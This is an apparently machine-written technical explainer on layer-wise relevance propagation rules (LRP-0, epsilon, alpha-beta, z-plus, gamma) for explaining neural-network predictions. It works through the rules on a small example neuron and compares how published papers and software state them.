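# Layer-wise relevance propagation rules and how to combine them across layers

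## How relevance is passed back from one layer to the one before

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) is a method for explaining a single prediction of a neural network. For example, a network that labels photographs takes in pixel values and outputs a score for each label it has learned. LRP divides one of those scores among the pixels. Each pixel's share is its relevance, R, which is positive for evidence in favor of the label and negative for evidence against it. Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015) introduced the method in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, and most of the notation below comes from that paper.

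Colouring each pixel by its relevance gives a heatmap, an image of the same shape as the photograph that shows where the evidence lay. The choice of colours is a convention. *Resolving challenges in deep learning-based analyses of histopathological images using explanation methods*, a study of tissue images, uses red for pixels in favour of the class and blue for pixels that contradict it. Before colouring, one usually divides all relevances by the largest absolute value, so that they lie between −1 and 1. Every heatmap then has at least one pixel at full strength, even if the evidence was weak. Bach and colleagues noticed that noise can dominate the heatmap when the image contains none of the classes, and suggested dividing by the maximum over a whole set of images instead. The method also applies to other input features, such as words in a text or readings from a sensor.

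### Weights, activations and logits

The easiest model to explain is a linear one, which multiplies each input x_i by a fixed number w_i, its weight, and adds up the results together with a constant b, the bias:

f(x) = w_1 x_1 + w_2 x_2 + … + b

In a linear model, input i adds w_i x_i to the score, so that is its relevance. Samek, Arras and colleagues start from this case in *Explaining the Decisions of Convolutional and Recurrent Neural Networks* because it has the properties they want from any explanation. The relevances add up to the score (apart from the bias), they depend on both the input and how the model uses it, and their signs show whether each input raised or lowered the score.

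An older approach, sensitivity analysis, measures how much the score would change if an input changed slightly. For a linear model, this is the input's weight, or the weight's square or absolute value, regardless of the input's value. *Interpreting the Predictions of Complex ML Models by Layer-wise Relevance Propagation* (Samek, Montavon and colleagues, 2016) illustrates the difference with a photograph of a scooter. Sensitivity analysis highlights stretches of empty street, because a motorbike-like shape there would raise the score. LRP attributes the photograph's actual score to its pixels, and in this example it highlights only the scooter-like structures.

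A neural network consists of many small units, called neurons, arranged in layers. Each neuron does what the linear model does and then one thing more. It multiplies the values from the layer below by its weights, sums them, adds its bias, and passes the total through a simple nonlinear function. The value that comes out is the neuron's activation. In the networks that matter most here the nonlinear function is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which leaves positive totals as they are and turns negative ones into zero. For a neuron j with inputs i:

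z_ij = a_i w_ij

z_j = Σ_i z_ij + b_j

a_j = max(0, z_j)

The contribution of input i to neuron j, written z_ij, is the input's activation times the weight on the connection. Contributions can be negative even when all activations are positive, because weights can be negative.

Image networks mainly use two kinds of layer, dense and convolutional. In a dense layer, also called fully connected, every neuron receives every activation of the layer below. In a convolutional layer, each neuron receives only a small patch, and neurons at different positions use the same weights, so the layer applies the same set of small pattern detectors across the image. Convolutional layers are typically near the input and dense ones near the output. The difference matters a good deal for the choice of LRP rule but hardly affects the arithmetic, since both kinds compute weighted sums and a convolutional neuron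 just has fewer inputs.

The last layer produces one score per class, called the logit. Most classifiers then apply a softmax function, which exponentiates the logits and divides each result by their total, so that the outputs sum to 1 like probabilities. LRP usually starts before that step. The softmax probability for "cat" can rise because the logit for "dog" fell, even if the evidence for a cat is unchanged, so dividing that probability among the pixels would mix evidence about both classes. The logit for "cat" is a weighted sum of activations, which LRP can break down like any other neuron's total. Samek, Arras and colleagues read it as the total evidence for the class. *Explaining the unique nature of individual gait patterns with deep learning*, which applies LRP to gait data rather than photographs, also starts at the model output after removing any final softmax layer. *Local Additive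 Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026), a survey of methods that divide a prediction among its inputs, likewise defines the quantity to be explained as the logit of a target class.

The backward pass starts at the chosen class's output neuron, whose relevance equals its logit, and every other output neuron gets zero relevance. The chosen class doesn't have to be the one the network predicted. If the network misclassified a cat as a dog, one can start from "cat" to see which parts of the image counted as evidence for a cat. *What is relevant in a text document?* describes redistributing relevance separately for each possible class, which gives every word one relevance value per class.

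### Splitting and summing

Suppose the relevances of one layer are known. Getting those of the layer below takes two operations. Each neuron j splits its relevance R_j into shares, one for each of its inputs; write R_i←j for the share that goes from j down to input i. Then each input adds up the shares that come to it from all the neurons it feeds:

R_i = Σ_j R_i←j

If a neuron feeds two others and receives a relevance share of 2 from one and −0.5 from the other, its relevance is the sum, 1.5. Repeating this process layer by layer carries the relevance back to the input.

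Bach and colleagues add one requirement, that the shares a neuron hands down must sum to what it had:

Σ_i R_i←j = R_j

The shares of relevance passed between two layers add up to the upper layer's total when grouped by sender and to the lower layer's total when grouped by receiver, so the two totals are equal. This property is called conservation. If it holds at every layer, the pixels' relevances add up to the logit, and one can read each pixel's relevance as a portion of the score.

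Conservation alone does not determine how relevance is split among the inputs. The 2015 paper defines LRP by a set of constraints, which many different procedures can satisfy, and gives an example of a bad one, in which each input receives relevance in proportion to the absolute size of its contribution. The shares sum correctly, but they all have the same sign, so every pixel of a cat picture counts as evidence for the cat, including the pixels that lowered the score. LRP therefore also needs a propagation rule to determine the split.

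### LRP-0 and the example neuron

The basic rule, LRP-0, splits relevance in proportion to the signed contributions:

R_i←j = (z_ij / z_j) · R_j

Combined with the summing step, this gives the full formula for one layer:

R_i = Σ_j (a_i w_ij / z_j) · R_j

An input that supplies half of a neuron's total receives half of that neuron's relevance. An input with an activation of zero contributes nothing, so it receives no relevance. A ReLU neuron that outputs zero therefore has no relevance to pass back.

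The LRP-0 formula contains neither the activation function nor its derivative. The function affects the result only through the activation it produced, which helped determine how much relevance the neuron received from the layer above. Bach and colleagues could therefore apply the same scheme to activation functions that are not smooth, or not even continuous.

A small example neuron is enough to compare the rules. It has three inputs with activations 2, 1 and 3, weights 1, 2 and −1, and no bias. Its weighted sum is 2 + 2 − 3 = 1, which ReLU leaves unchanged, and its relevance is also 1.

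| Input | Activation | Weight | Contribution | Share under LRP-0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Second | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Third | 3 | −1 | −3 | −3 |
| Total | | | 1 | 1 |

In this example, LRP-0 returns the contributions exactly because the neuron's relevance equals its output. If the relevance were 0.5, the shares would be 1, 1 and −1.5. Splitting the original relevance of 1 by absolute value would give 2/7, 2/7 and 3/7, so the largest positive share would go to the only input that lowered the output.

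The third input counts as evidence against the class because it lowered the activation of a neuron that was evidence for the class. Had the neuron's relevance been −1, the shares would have been −2, −2 and 3. The third input's share would then have been positive because the input lowered the activation of a neuron that was evidence against the class.

In this example, LRP-0 splits a relevance of 1 into shares of 2, 2 and −3, which sum to 1 but have absolute values that add up to 7. The shares are this large because the contributions nearly cancel. Support of 4 and opposition of 3 leave an output of 1, and LRP-0 passes both back in full. The shares account for the output accurately, but a heatmap of them can show strong red and strong blue even when the net effect is weak.

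It can also build up from layer to layer. Suppose the third input is itself a neuron, with an output of 3 made up of contributions 6, 6 and −9. Its relevance is −3, which LRP-0 splits into −6, −6 and 9. The absolute values of these shares add up to 21, compared with 3 for the relevance being split. When an input receives shares from many neurons above it, large positive and negative amounts may offset each other, but this is not guaranteed.

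The shares can also grow without limit as z_j approaches zero, and the formula is undefined when z_j is zero. If the third input of the example neuron rises from 3 to 3.9, the neuron's output drops to 0.1. If its relevance stays at 1, the shares become 20, 20 and −39. Bach and colleagues described this unbounded growth as a drawback when they presented the rule.

### Where the bias takes a share

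The example neuron has no bias, which is why its shares add up so neatly. Most real neurons have one. The bias is part of z_j, the number by which LRP-0 divides, but it is not one of the inputs that receive a share. The inputs together get only

Σ_i R_i←j = R_j · (1 − b_j / z_j)

A bias can absorb relevance or add to the relevance that the inputs receive. If the example neuron has a bias of 1 and its relevance stays at 1, its total becomes 2 and the inputs' shares become 1, 1 and −1.5. These sum to 0.5, and the bias absorbs the other 0.5. With a bias of −0.5 and the same relevance, the total falls to 0.5 and the shares become 4, 4 and −6, which sum to 2, twice the neuron's relevance.

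Samek, Arras and colleagues account for the bias by treating it as an extra input whose activation is always 1 and whose weight is b_j. Conservation is then exact, but some of the relevance ends up on the biases, which correspond to no pixel, so the pixел relevances add up to the logit only approximately. Bach and colleagues mention another option, which is to redistribute the bias's share among the inputs. An even split would give each input of the example neuron (with the bias of 1) another sixth. This restores the sum but credits the inputs with relevance that came from the bias. *Software for dataset-wide XAI* (Anders, Neumann and colleagues, 2026), a paper on software for LRP and related methods, states LRP-0 with the bias in the denominator and does not treat it further.

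Conservation still has some use, but checking whether a heatmap sums to the logit is not enough to tell whether the heatmap is right. Biases alone can make the sum differ from the logit, and a heatmap with the correct sum can still be as misleading as the absolute-value split. Sarpong and Commey list the conservation rule among five modelling choices that define methods of this kind, and argue that anyone who publishes a heatmap should state those choices.

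### From one rule to several

The 2015 paper that introduced LRP applied it to two families of image classifier then in common use, multilayer networks and "bag of words" models. The latter summarize an image by statistics of its local patterns and pass these to a separate classifier. The paper came largely from the Fraunhofer Heinrich Hertz Institute and the Technical University of Berlin, and its first author now publishes as Sebastian Lapuschkin. Its experiments included artificial pictures of circles and polygons, handwritten digits, and a pre-trained network for the 1,000 categories of the ImageNet challenge. The ImageNet experiment showed that LRP can be applied to an existing network without retraining it.

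For networks, the paper offered LRP-0 along with variants meant to limit its large shares. It selected one formula and used it at each step from the output down to the pixels. In December of the same year, *Explaining NonLinear Classification Decisions with Deep Taylor Decomposition* (Montavon, Bach and colleagues, 2015) provided a theoretical basis for part of this approach. Deep Taylor decomposition approximates each neuron by a linear function around a reference point and uses the terms of that function as the shares. Different reference points yield different rules, and LRP-0 corresponds to a reference point at which all inputs are zero.

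Anders and colleagues judge that the early practice of applying a single rule to every layer gave subpar explanations. They particularly criticize LRP-0, which they equate with the simpler method Gradient × Input. They describe composites, which assign different rules to different layers, as current best practice.

There are several rules because conservation does not determine how relevance is split, and the most obvious split, LRP-0, produces large shares of opposite sign wherever contributions nearly cancel. Layers also differ in what they compute and in the values they receive, which is why Samek, Montavon and colleagues concluded in 2016 that no single rule works equally well for all models and datasets.

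## The epsilon rule and the noise it is meant to remove

In a ReLU network, LRP-0 gives exactly the same heatmap as Gradient × Input, which multiplies each pixel's value by the gradient, the derivative of the class score with respect to that pixel. Gradients in deep networks are erratic, so LRP-0 heatmaps are too. The epsilon rule, which Bach and colleagues proposed alongside LRP-0 in 2015, adds one number to the LRP-0 formula.

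### Why LRP-0 equals Gradient × Input

The proof only has to follow one layer. Write each neuron's relevance as its activation times some factor c:

R_j = a_j c_j

For the output neuron of the chosen class, the relevance is the logit itself, so c is 1. Substituting this form into the LRP-0 formula and moving a_i outside the sum gives

R_i = Σ_j (a_i w_ij / z_j) · a_j c_j = a_i · Σ_j w_ij (a_j / z_j) c_j

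The lower neuron's relevance is therefore also its activation times a factor, and that factor is

c_i = Σ_j w_ij (a_j / z_j) c_j

The ratio a_j / z_j is 1 for an active ReLU neuron, which outputs its total z_j unchanged, and 0 for an inactive one, which outputs zero.

The gradient follows the same recipe. By the chain rule, the derivative of the score with respect to a_i is a sum over the neurons that i feeds. Each term is the weight w_ij, times the slope of the ReLU at z_j, times the derivative of the score with respect to a_j. The slope is 1 for a positive total and 0 for a negative one, just like the gate. Both calculations start from 1 at the output and use the same formula at every layer, so c_i is the derivative of the score with respect to a_i. At the pixels this gives

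R_i = x_i · ∂f/∂x_i

The example neuron's derivatives with respect to its inputs are its weights, 1, 2 and −1. Multiplying them by the activations 2, 1 and 3 gives 2, 2 and −3, the same shares that LRP-0 gives.

The equality depends on two conditions. First, z_j has to include the bias, as it does in the formula Koenen and Wright (2023) use to state the equivalence in *Interpreting Deep Neural Networks with the Package innsight*. Without the bias, the ratio a_j / z_j would no longer be 1 for an active neuron. Second, ReLU has to be the only activation function. *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (2017) proves a more general result, in which LRP-0 is the chain rule with each slope replaced by the ratio of the neuron's output to its total. The ratio and the slope are equal for ReLU, but they can differ widely for tanh, which levels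 off at 1. At a total of 2, the ratio for tanh is about 0.48 and the slope about 0.07, so LRP-0 passes back almost seven times as much as the gradient does.

The equality also means that small denominators don't make the shares explode when LRP-0 is the rule in every layer of a ReLU network. When the example neuron's total fell to 0.1 and its relevance stayed at 1, LRP-0 produced shares of 20, 20 and −39. With LRP-0 in every layer, the relevance is instead 0.1 times c_j, so the shares are 2c_j, 2c_j and −3.9c_j. *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025) points out that computing LRP-0 as Gradient × Input has the practical advantage of involving no fraction, so no denominator needs protecting.

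The remaining problem is that this neuron adds only 0.1c_j to the score but passes back amounts twenty and thirty-nine times as large. If its total dropped by slightly more than 0.1, it would pass back nothing.

### Gradient shattering

Balduzzi, Frean and colleagues (2017), in *The Shattered Gradients Problem*, studied how gradients change as networks get deeper. They wanted to understand why deep networks are hard to train, rather than to study heatmaps. They built small networks that map one number to another, with 200 ReLU neurons in each hidden layer and random, untrained weights, and computed the gradient at 256 evenly spaced inputs between −2 and 2. With one hidden layer, the gradient resembled a random walk, so neighbouring inputs had similar gradients. With 24 layers, it looked like white noise, and the gradient at one input did not help predict the gradient at the next.

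Counting paths explains why the gradients for two inputs become less correlated with depth. The gradient is a sum over all paths from input to output that run only through active neurons, and each path adds the product of its weights. Suppose each of two inputs activates half the neurons in every layer, and a quarter of the neurons are active for both. Then half the neurons active for the first input are also active for the second. A path counts towards both gradients only if every neuron on it is active for both inputs, so the fraction of shared paths halves with each layer. Because the weights are random, paths that are active for only one input add nothing to the correlation. After L layers the correlation is 1/2^L, or about 0.001 for ten layers.

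When this happens, the gradient of the score jumps but the score doesn't. Two photographs that look identical to a person can have almost the same pixel values and score but quite different gradients. Since LRP-0 multiplies the pixel values by the gradient, the two heatmaps will also differ.

This result should be applied with caution to the heatmaps of real networks. The analysis holds for untrained networks, and Balduzzi and colleagues expect shattering to decrease during training but leave open how the two interact. The analysis also assumes that two inputs share a quarter of the neurons, which is an average and doesn't hold for every pair. The correlation also depends on the architecture. Residual networks have skip connections, which carry a layer's input past the layer and add it to the output. If such a network also uses batch normalization, a step that standardizes the values inside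 the network, the correlation falls only in proportion to 1/√L. For 100 layers, the theory predicts a correlation of about 0.1, or 0.7 if the network also scales what each layer adds to a tenth of its size.

The theorem also concerns the same derivative at different inputs, not neighbouring pixels in one image, so it doesn't directly imply that a single heatmap will look speckled. In *Towards Best Practice in Explaining Neural Network Decisions with LRP*, Kohlbrenner, Bauer and colleagues (2019) nevertheless attribute the overly complex heatmaps that LRP-0 gives on VGG-16, an image network with 16 layers of weights, to shattering. They say LRP-0 works well on shallower networks. Samek and colleagues conclude that one should use LRP-0 only for simple functions, such as the very top layers of a convolutional network.

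### Adding epsilon to the denominator

The epsilon rule is LRP-0 with a larger denominator:

R_i = Σ_j z_ij / (z_j + ε · sign(z_j)) · R_j

ε is a positive number that the user chooses, and sign(z_j) is 1 for a positive total and −1 for a negative one. Implementations have to give a total of zero one of these signs, since otherwise they would still divide by zero. The sign term ensures that ε moves the denominator away from zero. Without it, a total of −0.25 and an ε of 0.25 would cancel. The sign term hardly matters in the hidden layers of a ReLU network, because a neuron with a negative total outputs zero and has no relevance to pass on, but it does matter when explaining a class whose logit is negative.

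For the example neuron, which has a total of 1 and a relevance of 1, the rule gives these shares:

| Epsilon | First input | Second input | Third input | Sum | Sum of absolute values |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (LRP-0) | 2 | 2 | −3 | 1 | 7 |
| 0.25 | 1.6 | 1.6 | −2.4 | 0.8 | 5.6 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | −1.5 | 0.5 | 3.5 |

For a neuron with a positive total and no bias, the inputs together receive the fraction

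z_j / (z_j + ε)

of its relevance. With epsilon at 0.25, a neuron with a total of 10 keeps 98% of its relevance, one with a total of 1 keeps 80%, one with a total of 0.25 keeps half, and one with a total of 0.01 keeps 4%.

Repeating the earlier substitution shows what this does to the gradient. The factor in the lower layer becomes

c_i = Σ_j w_ij · a_j / (z_j + ε) · c_j

This is still the chain rule, except that the gate increases gradually from 0 toward 1 as the neuron's total rises, instead of jumping to 1 when the neuron becomes active. *Faster ISNet for Background Bias Mitigation on Deep Neural Networks* (2024) derives the same form and calls the gate the "Attenuated Step". It uses this result to explain why optimizing epsilon-rule heatmaps had worked better than optimizing LRP-0 heatmaps.

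The gradual gate could plausibly reduce some of the noise. When an image changes slightly, the neurons that switch on or off are mostly those whose totals were close to zero. Under LRP-0, each of them adds or withdraws its full shares in one step. Under the epsilon rule, its shares are close to zero when it switches, so its contribution to the heatmap changes smoothly. This works only if epsilon is large enough, since the gate is already half open when the total equals epsilon. With an epsilon of one millionth, the gate is effectively on-off.

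### What epsilon damps

Researchers often credit the epsilon rule with removing small or contradictory contributions. Kohlbrenner and colleagues write that it diminishes the effect of "weak and noisy" mappings z_ij, the contributions of single inputs. Anders and colleagues write that it helps absorb weak or contradictory explanations, and that results become sparser and less noisy as epsilon increases. Samek and colleagues write that the extra term absorbs some relevance when the contributions to a neuron's activation are weak or contradictory.

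The first of these descriptions is wrong within one neuron. Epsilon appears only in the denominator, which is the same for all the neuron's inputs, so all their shares shrink by the same factor. The example neuron's shares are in the ratio 2 : 2 : −3 at every epsilon in the table. Inputs with tiny contributions, and inputs like the third that contradict the others, lose the same fraction of their shares as the rest. The sum of absolute values is seven times the net sum in every row, so the cancellation that makes LRP-0 heatmaps hard to read remains in full.

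The wording in Samek and colleagues is more accurate because it concerns the neuron as a whole. Epsilon reduces relevance most when a neuron's total is small, which happens if all its contributions are weak or if strong ones nearly cancel. Contradiction alone doesn't cause much damping. A neuron with contributions of 40 and −30 has a total of 10, so with epsilon at 0.25 it keeps 98% of its relevance, and the opposing input keeps 98% of its negative share. A neuron with a single contribution of 0.1 loses 71%, although its evidence is consistent, because that evidence is weak.

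The heatmap can still change a lot, because each input's relevance is the sum of its shares from many neurons, and epsilon damps those shares by different amounts. Suppose an input receives a share of 1 from a neuron with a total of 10 and a share of −2 from a neuron with a total of 0.1. Its relevance under LRP-0 is −1. With epsilon at 0.25, the shares become 0.98 and −0.57, and the relevance is about 0.4. The input now counts as evidence for the class instead of against it, although both shares kept their signs.

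So it is reasonable to say that epsilon filters out weakly activated neurons. This amounts to filtering out noise only if those neurons are mostly noise, which we can't tell from the formula. A faint but real feature, such as a distant animal in fog, might activate its detectors only weakly and lose its relevance too. The heatmap also becomes "sparser" only in a loose sense. No share becomes exactly zero at a finite epsilon, but many become too small to see after the heatmap is divided by its largest value.

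### Where the missing relevance goes

With epsilon at 0.25, the example neuron passes 0.8 of its relevance of 1 to its inputs. The other 0.2 is dropped from the backward pass. As with the bias, one can assign it to an extra input that contributes ε to the total but corresponds to no pixel. If the neuron also has a bias of 1, its total before adding epsilon is 2. The inputs then get 4/9 of the relevance, the bias gets 4/9 and epsilon gets 1/9.

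Deep Taylor decomposition, which derives each rule from a reference point, gives the loss a meaning. For the epsilon rule, according to Samek and colleagues, the reference point is the actual input multiplied by

δ = ε / (a_j + ε)

For the example neuron with epsilon at 0.25, δ is 0.2 and the reference point is (0.4, 0.2, 0.6). The neuron's output there is 0.4 + 0.4 − 0.6 = 0.2. The epsilon rule explains only the rise from 0.2 to 1, so the first 0.2 is missing from the explanation. Samek and colleagues see this reference point as an advantage because it is closer to the real data than the all-zero point of LRP-0 and so brings fewer irrelevant factors into the explanation. The more weakly a neuron responds, the closer its reference point is to the actual input and the smaller the rise left to explain.

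The losses compound from layer to layer. If every neuron in ten successive layers kept 80% of its relevance, only about 11% of the logit would reach the pixels. In real networks the fraction kept varies between neurons, and the sum can even go up. For example, if one neuron has a relevance of 3 and keeps 90% of it, while another has a relevance of −2 and keeps half, their sum is 1 before the step. Afterwards it is 2.7 − 1 = 1.7, because epsilon removed more negative relevance than positive.

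Conservation therefore fails, by an amount that depends on epsilon and on the image. Anders and colleagues consider this the rule's drawback and note that conservation holds only in a weaker form. *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* assumes in its equivalence proof that epsilon is negligible, which it says conservation requires anyway. With a large epsilon, a pixel's relevance is no longer its share of the score. Pixels in the same heatmap can still be compared, but comparing raw relevances between two images is risky because the images may have lost different amounts of relevance.

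### A guard against zero or a filter

People use epsilon either to prevent division by zero or to filter out noise, and the values they choose for these two purposes differ by several orders of magnitude. To prevent division by zero, Zennit, the LRP software that Anders and colleagues describe, uses a default epsilon of one millionth. At that setting, the example neuron keeps 99.9999% of its relevance, and the heatmap is practically identical to that of LRP-0. Filtering requires an epsilon comparable to the totals of the neurons it is supposed to damp. According to Zennit's documentation, epsilon "is not always only a stabilizer value".

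In practice, it isn't always clear whether epsilon is filtering noise or only guarding against division by zero. *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* (2026) uses an epsilon of 0.1 in every layer of a small ReLU network that models the Lorenz-63 system, a standard example of chaotic dynamics. The paper describes this value as relatively large and says it smooths the redistribution by damping neurons with small totals, yet the resulting importance scores still resemble Gradient × Input. Even a guard isn't entirely harmless, according to *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models*, because its value is somewhat arbitrary and its effect grows as the denominator shrinks. If a study reports using "the epsilon rule" without giving the value, readers can't tell whether it filtered anything.

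Giving the value of epsilon isn't quite enough either, because its effect depends on the size of the totals in each layer. An epsilon of 0.25 removes a fifth of the relevance of a neuron with a total of 1. It removes a quarter of one percent in a layer where totals are around 100, and 96% in a layer where they are around 0.01.

The scale of a layer is also partly arbitrary. Multiplying all the weights and biases that feed a hidden ReLU layer by ten, and dividing the weights that lead out of it by ten, doesn't change the function the network computes. The gradient doesn't change either, so the LRP-0 heatmaps stay the same. But under the epsilon rule with a fixed epsilon of 0.25, a neuron whose total rises from 1 to 10 keeps 98% of its relevance instead of 80%, so the two equivalent networks would get different heatmaps.

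The remedy is to set epsilon to a fraction of the root mean square of the layer's totals (the square root of their average square), as Montavon (2016) does in *Tutorial*, a page of worked LRP code that he last updated in 2019. He uses a fraction of 0.1 for one layer of a small network that reads handwritten digits, and 0.25 for a block of layers in the middle of VGG-16. Elsewhere the code adds only a billionth, to guard against division by zero. At a fraction of 0.25, a neuron whose total equals the root mean square keeps 80% of its relevance, and a neuron whose total is a tenth of that keeps 29%, whatever the layer's units. Multiplying the weights by ten also multiplies epsilon by ten, so the heatmap stays the same apart from the negligible effect of the guard.

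The code differs from the textbook rule in small ways. It has no sign term, which is safe there because it explains positive scores and neurons with negative totals carry no relevance. The text gives epsilon for the digit network as a fraction of the standard deviation, but the code doesn't subtract the mean first, so the two agree only if the totals average zero. The code also averages over all twelve digit images it explains at once, so explaining a digit alone would give a slightly different epsilon and heatmap. Zennit adds a fixed epsilon by default, but it also accepts a function that computes the stabilized denominator, so users can add the same kind of scaling.

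Raising epsilon strengthens the filter only up to a point. Once epsilon is much larger than every total in a layer, the retained fraction is close to z_j / ε, so doubling epsilon halves every share. The colours stay the same because the heatmap is divided by its largest value before it is drawn. In this limit, each neuron's shares are weighted by its own total, so strongly activated neurons dominate. Each neuron still divides relevance among its inputs in the same proportions as under LRP-0, including any large positive and negative shares that nearly cancel. To change those proportions, a rule has to treat positive and negative contributions differently.

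## Rules that favour positive contributions

The alpha-beta, z-plus and gamma rules change how a neuron divides its relevance between the inputs that raised its total and those that lowered it. They pass on all of the relevance, whereas the epsilon rule shrinks every share by the same factor and drops the remainder. They keep the shares small by giving less weight, or none, to the inputs that lowered the total, so their heatmaps show less of the evidence against the class, or show it in distorted amounts.

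### The three formulas

Let z_ij⁺ equal the contribution z_ij if it is positive and zero otherwise, and let z_ij⁻ equal z_ij if it is negative and zero otherwise. For each neuron j, let P_j be the sum of its positive contributions and N_j the sum of its negative ones. The example neuron has contributions 2, 2 and −3, so P_j is 4, N_j is −3 and the total is 1.

The alpha-beta rule, which Bach and colleagues proposed in 2015, normalizes the two groups separately:

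R_i = Σ_j (α · z_ij⁺ / P_j − β · z_ij⁻ / N_j) · R_j, with α − β = 1 and β ≥ 0

The fractions in each group are positive and add up to 1, so the supporting inputs together receive α times the neuron's relevance R_j, and the opposing inputs together receive −β times R_j. These amounts add up to R_j because α − β = 1.

The z-plus rule is the case with α at 1 and β at 0, where opposing inputs receive nothing:

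R_i = Σ_j (z_ij⁺ / P_j) · R_j

The gamma rule is LRP-0 with larger positive weights. Each positive weight is multiplied by 1 + γ, and negative weights stay as they are:

R_i = Σ_j a_i (w_ij + γ w_ij⁺) / (Σ_k a_k (w_kj + γ w_kj⁺)) · R_j

Here w_ij⁺ is the weight if it is positive and zero otherwise, and k runs over all the inputs of neuron j. With γ at 0.25, the example neuron's contributions become 2.5, 2.5 and −3, which add up to 2. Dividing each by this sum gives shares of 1.25, 1.25 and −1.5.

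| Rule | First input | Second input | Third input | Sum of absolute values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LRP-0 | 2 | 2 | −3 | 7 |
| Gamma 0.25 | 1.25 | 1.25 | −1.5 | 4 |
| Alpha 2, beta 1 | 1 | 1 | −1 | 3 |
| Gamma 1 | 0.8 | 0.8 | −0.6 | 2.2 |
| z-plus | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 1 |

The shares in every row add up to 1, the neuron's relevance.

In Anders and colleagues' formulas, a positive bias is added to the positive denominator and a negative bias to the negative one, and the gamma rule enlarges a positive bias along with the positive weights. If the example neuron had a bias of 1, z-plus would divide by 5 instead of 4. The first two inputs would get 0.4 each and the bias would absorb 0.2.

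For non-negative inputs, the gamma rule multiplies positive contributions by 1 + γ. Only the proportions matter, so this gives the same shares as dividing the negative contributions by 1 + γ. At γ = 0, the rule is LRP-0. Negative contributions count for half at γ = 1 and a tenth at γ = 9. As γ goes to infinity, their weight goes to zero and the rule becomes z-plus.

### Two ways to write beta

Published formulas for the alpha-beta rule use two sign conventions for β. Samek and colleagues put a minus sign in front of β and require α − β = 1, and the usual setting is α = 2, β = 1. *Resilience of Bayesian Layer-Wise Explanations under Adversarial Attacks* (Carbone, Bortolussi and Sanguinetti, 2021) uses the same convention. Kohlbrenner and colleagues put a plus sign in front of β and require α + β = 1, so the same setting is written α = 2, β = −1. Both versions assign relevances of 1, 1 and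 −1 to the example neuron's inputs.

Mixing the two sign conventions breaks the rule. The formula in Anders and colleagues has the minus sign, but their text requires α + β = 1 and lists α = 2, β = −1 as a common choice. Using these values in the formula as written subtracts a negative number, so the third input's share becomes +1. The shares are then 1, 1 and 1, which sum to three times the neuron's relevance, and the input that lowered the output is treated as having supported it. For any α and β that sum to 1, the shares from this formula sum to 1 − 2β times the neuron's relevance, so relevance is conserved only if β is zero.

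The documentation of Zennit has a similar slip. It gives defaults of α = 2 and β = 1, but says the software raises an error if the two values "do not sum to one, or are negative". The defaults sum to 3, so the condition presumably refers to the difference α − β. Anyone who copies a setting from a paper into software should check the sign of β. One way is to run the rule on a single neuron with no bias and contributions of both signs, and see whether the shares sum to one.

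### Why the shares stay bounded

LRP-0 divides by the difference between the positive and negative contributions, so it produces very large shares when they nearly cancel. The alpha-beta rule divides by P_j and N_j separately, and neither becomes small when the two cancel. Each input's share stays between −β and α times the neuron's relevance.

When the example neuron's third input was 3.9 and the neuron's relevance was still 1, LRP-0 gave shares of 20, 20 and −39. The alpha-beta rule with alpha 2 and beta 1 still gives 1, 1 and −1, and z-plus still gives 0.5, 0.5 and 0.

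The gamma rule has a looser bound. Its denominator is the neuron's total plus γP_j, which is larger than γP_j for an active neuron. An active neuron's negative contributions are together smaller in size than its positive ones, so the negative shares add up in size to less than 1/γ times the relevance, and the positive shares to less than 1 + 1/γ times. With γ at 0.25, these limits are 4 and 5. In the example with the third input at 3.9, the shares are about 2.3, 2.3 and −3.5.

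The gamma rule has the same denominator as the epsilon rule would if epsilon were γP_j, a fraction of each neuron's own positive contributions. For the example neuron with γ at 0.25, that epsilon is 1. The epsilon rule with that value gives shares of 1, 1 and −1.5 and drops the remaining 0.5. The gamma rule divides this 0.5 among the supporting inputs in proportion to their contributions, which gives 1.25, 1.25 and −1.5. So gamma damps weakly activated neurons as epsilon does, but conserves relevance. It also avoids epsilon's problem with units, because multiplying a layer's weights and biases by ten also multiplies P_j by ten and leaves the shares unchanged.

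The bounds also prevent the jumps that LRP-0 produces when a neuron switches on. Under all these rules, a neuron's relevance is proportional to its output, so a neuron that has just switched on has almost no relevance. If no share can exceed a fixed multiple of that relevance, every share the neuron passes back is also close to zero.

These limits apply to one neuron at a time. With α = 2 and β = 1, a neuron with a relevance of 1 passes down positive shares totalling 2 and negative shares totalling −1, or 3 in absolute terms. If shares from different neurons never offset each other, the total absolute relevance could triple at every layer and reach 59,049 times the logit after ten layers, whereas under z-plus it can't grow.

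### The derivation of z-plus and its link to Excitation Backprop

Bach and colleagues constructed the alpha-beta rule directly, but z-plus also follows from deep Taylor decomposition, which derives rules from reference points. Samek and colleagues find the reference point for z-plus by starting from the actual input and reducing all the inputs with positive weights by the same percentage until the neuron's output almost reaches zero, while leaving the other inputs unchanged.

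In the example neuron, reducing the first two inputs by 25%, from 2 and 1 to 1.5 and 0.75, while keeping the third at 3 brings the total to 1.5 + 1.5 − 3 = 0. Returning to the actual input raises the first input by 0.5 and the second by 0.25. Multiplied by their weights, 1 and 2, these increases each add 0.5 to the output, which is the z-plus share of each input.

Under z-plus, the third input gets no relevance because its value at the reference point is the same as its actual value. In effect, z-plus holds this opposing input fixed and attributes relevance to the supporting inputs for raising the output despite it. LRP-0 uses a reference point where every input is zero, so it also assigns relevance to the opposing input. The gamma rule lies between the two. With γ = 0.25, one reference point that yields its shares is (0.75, 0.375, 1.5), where the supporting inputs are 62.5% below their actual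 values and the third is 50% below.

The derivation approximates a neuron's relevance as its activation times a positive constant, but below the top layer that factor depends on the activations. Samek and colleagues argue that this dependence is very weak because two nested sums dilute it. Carbone and colleagues note that, within the alpha-beta family, the derivation covers only α = 1 and β = 0, so it doesn't justify the popular setting of α = 2 and β = 1.

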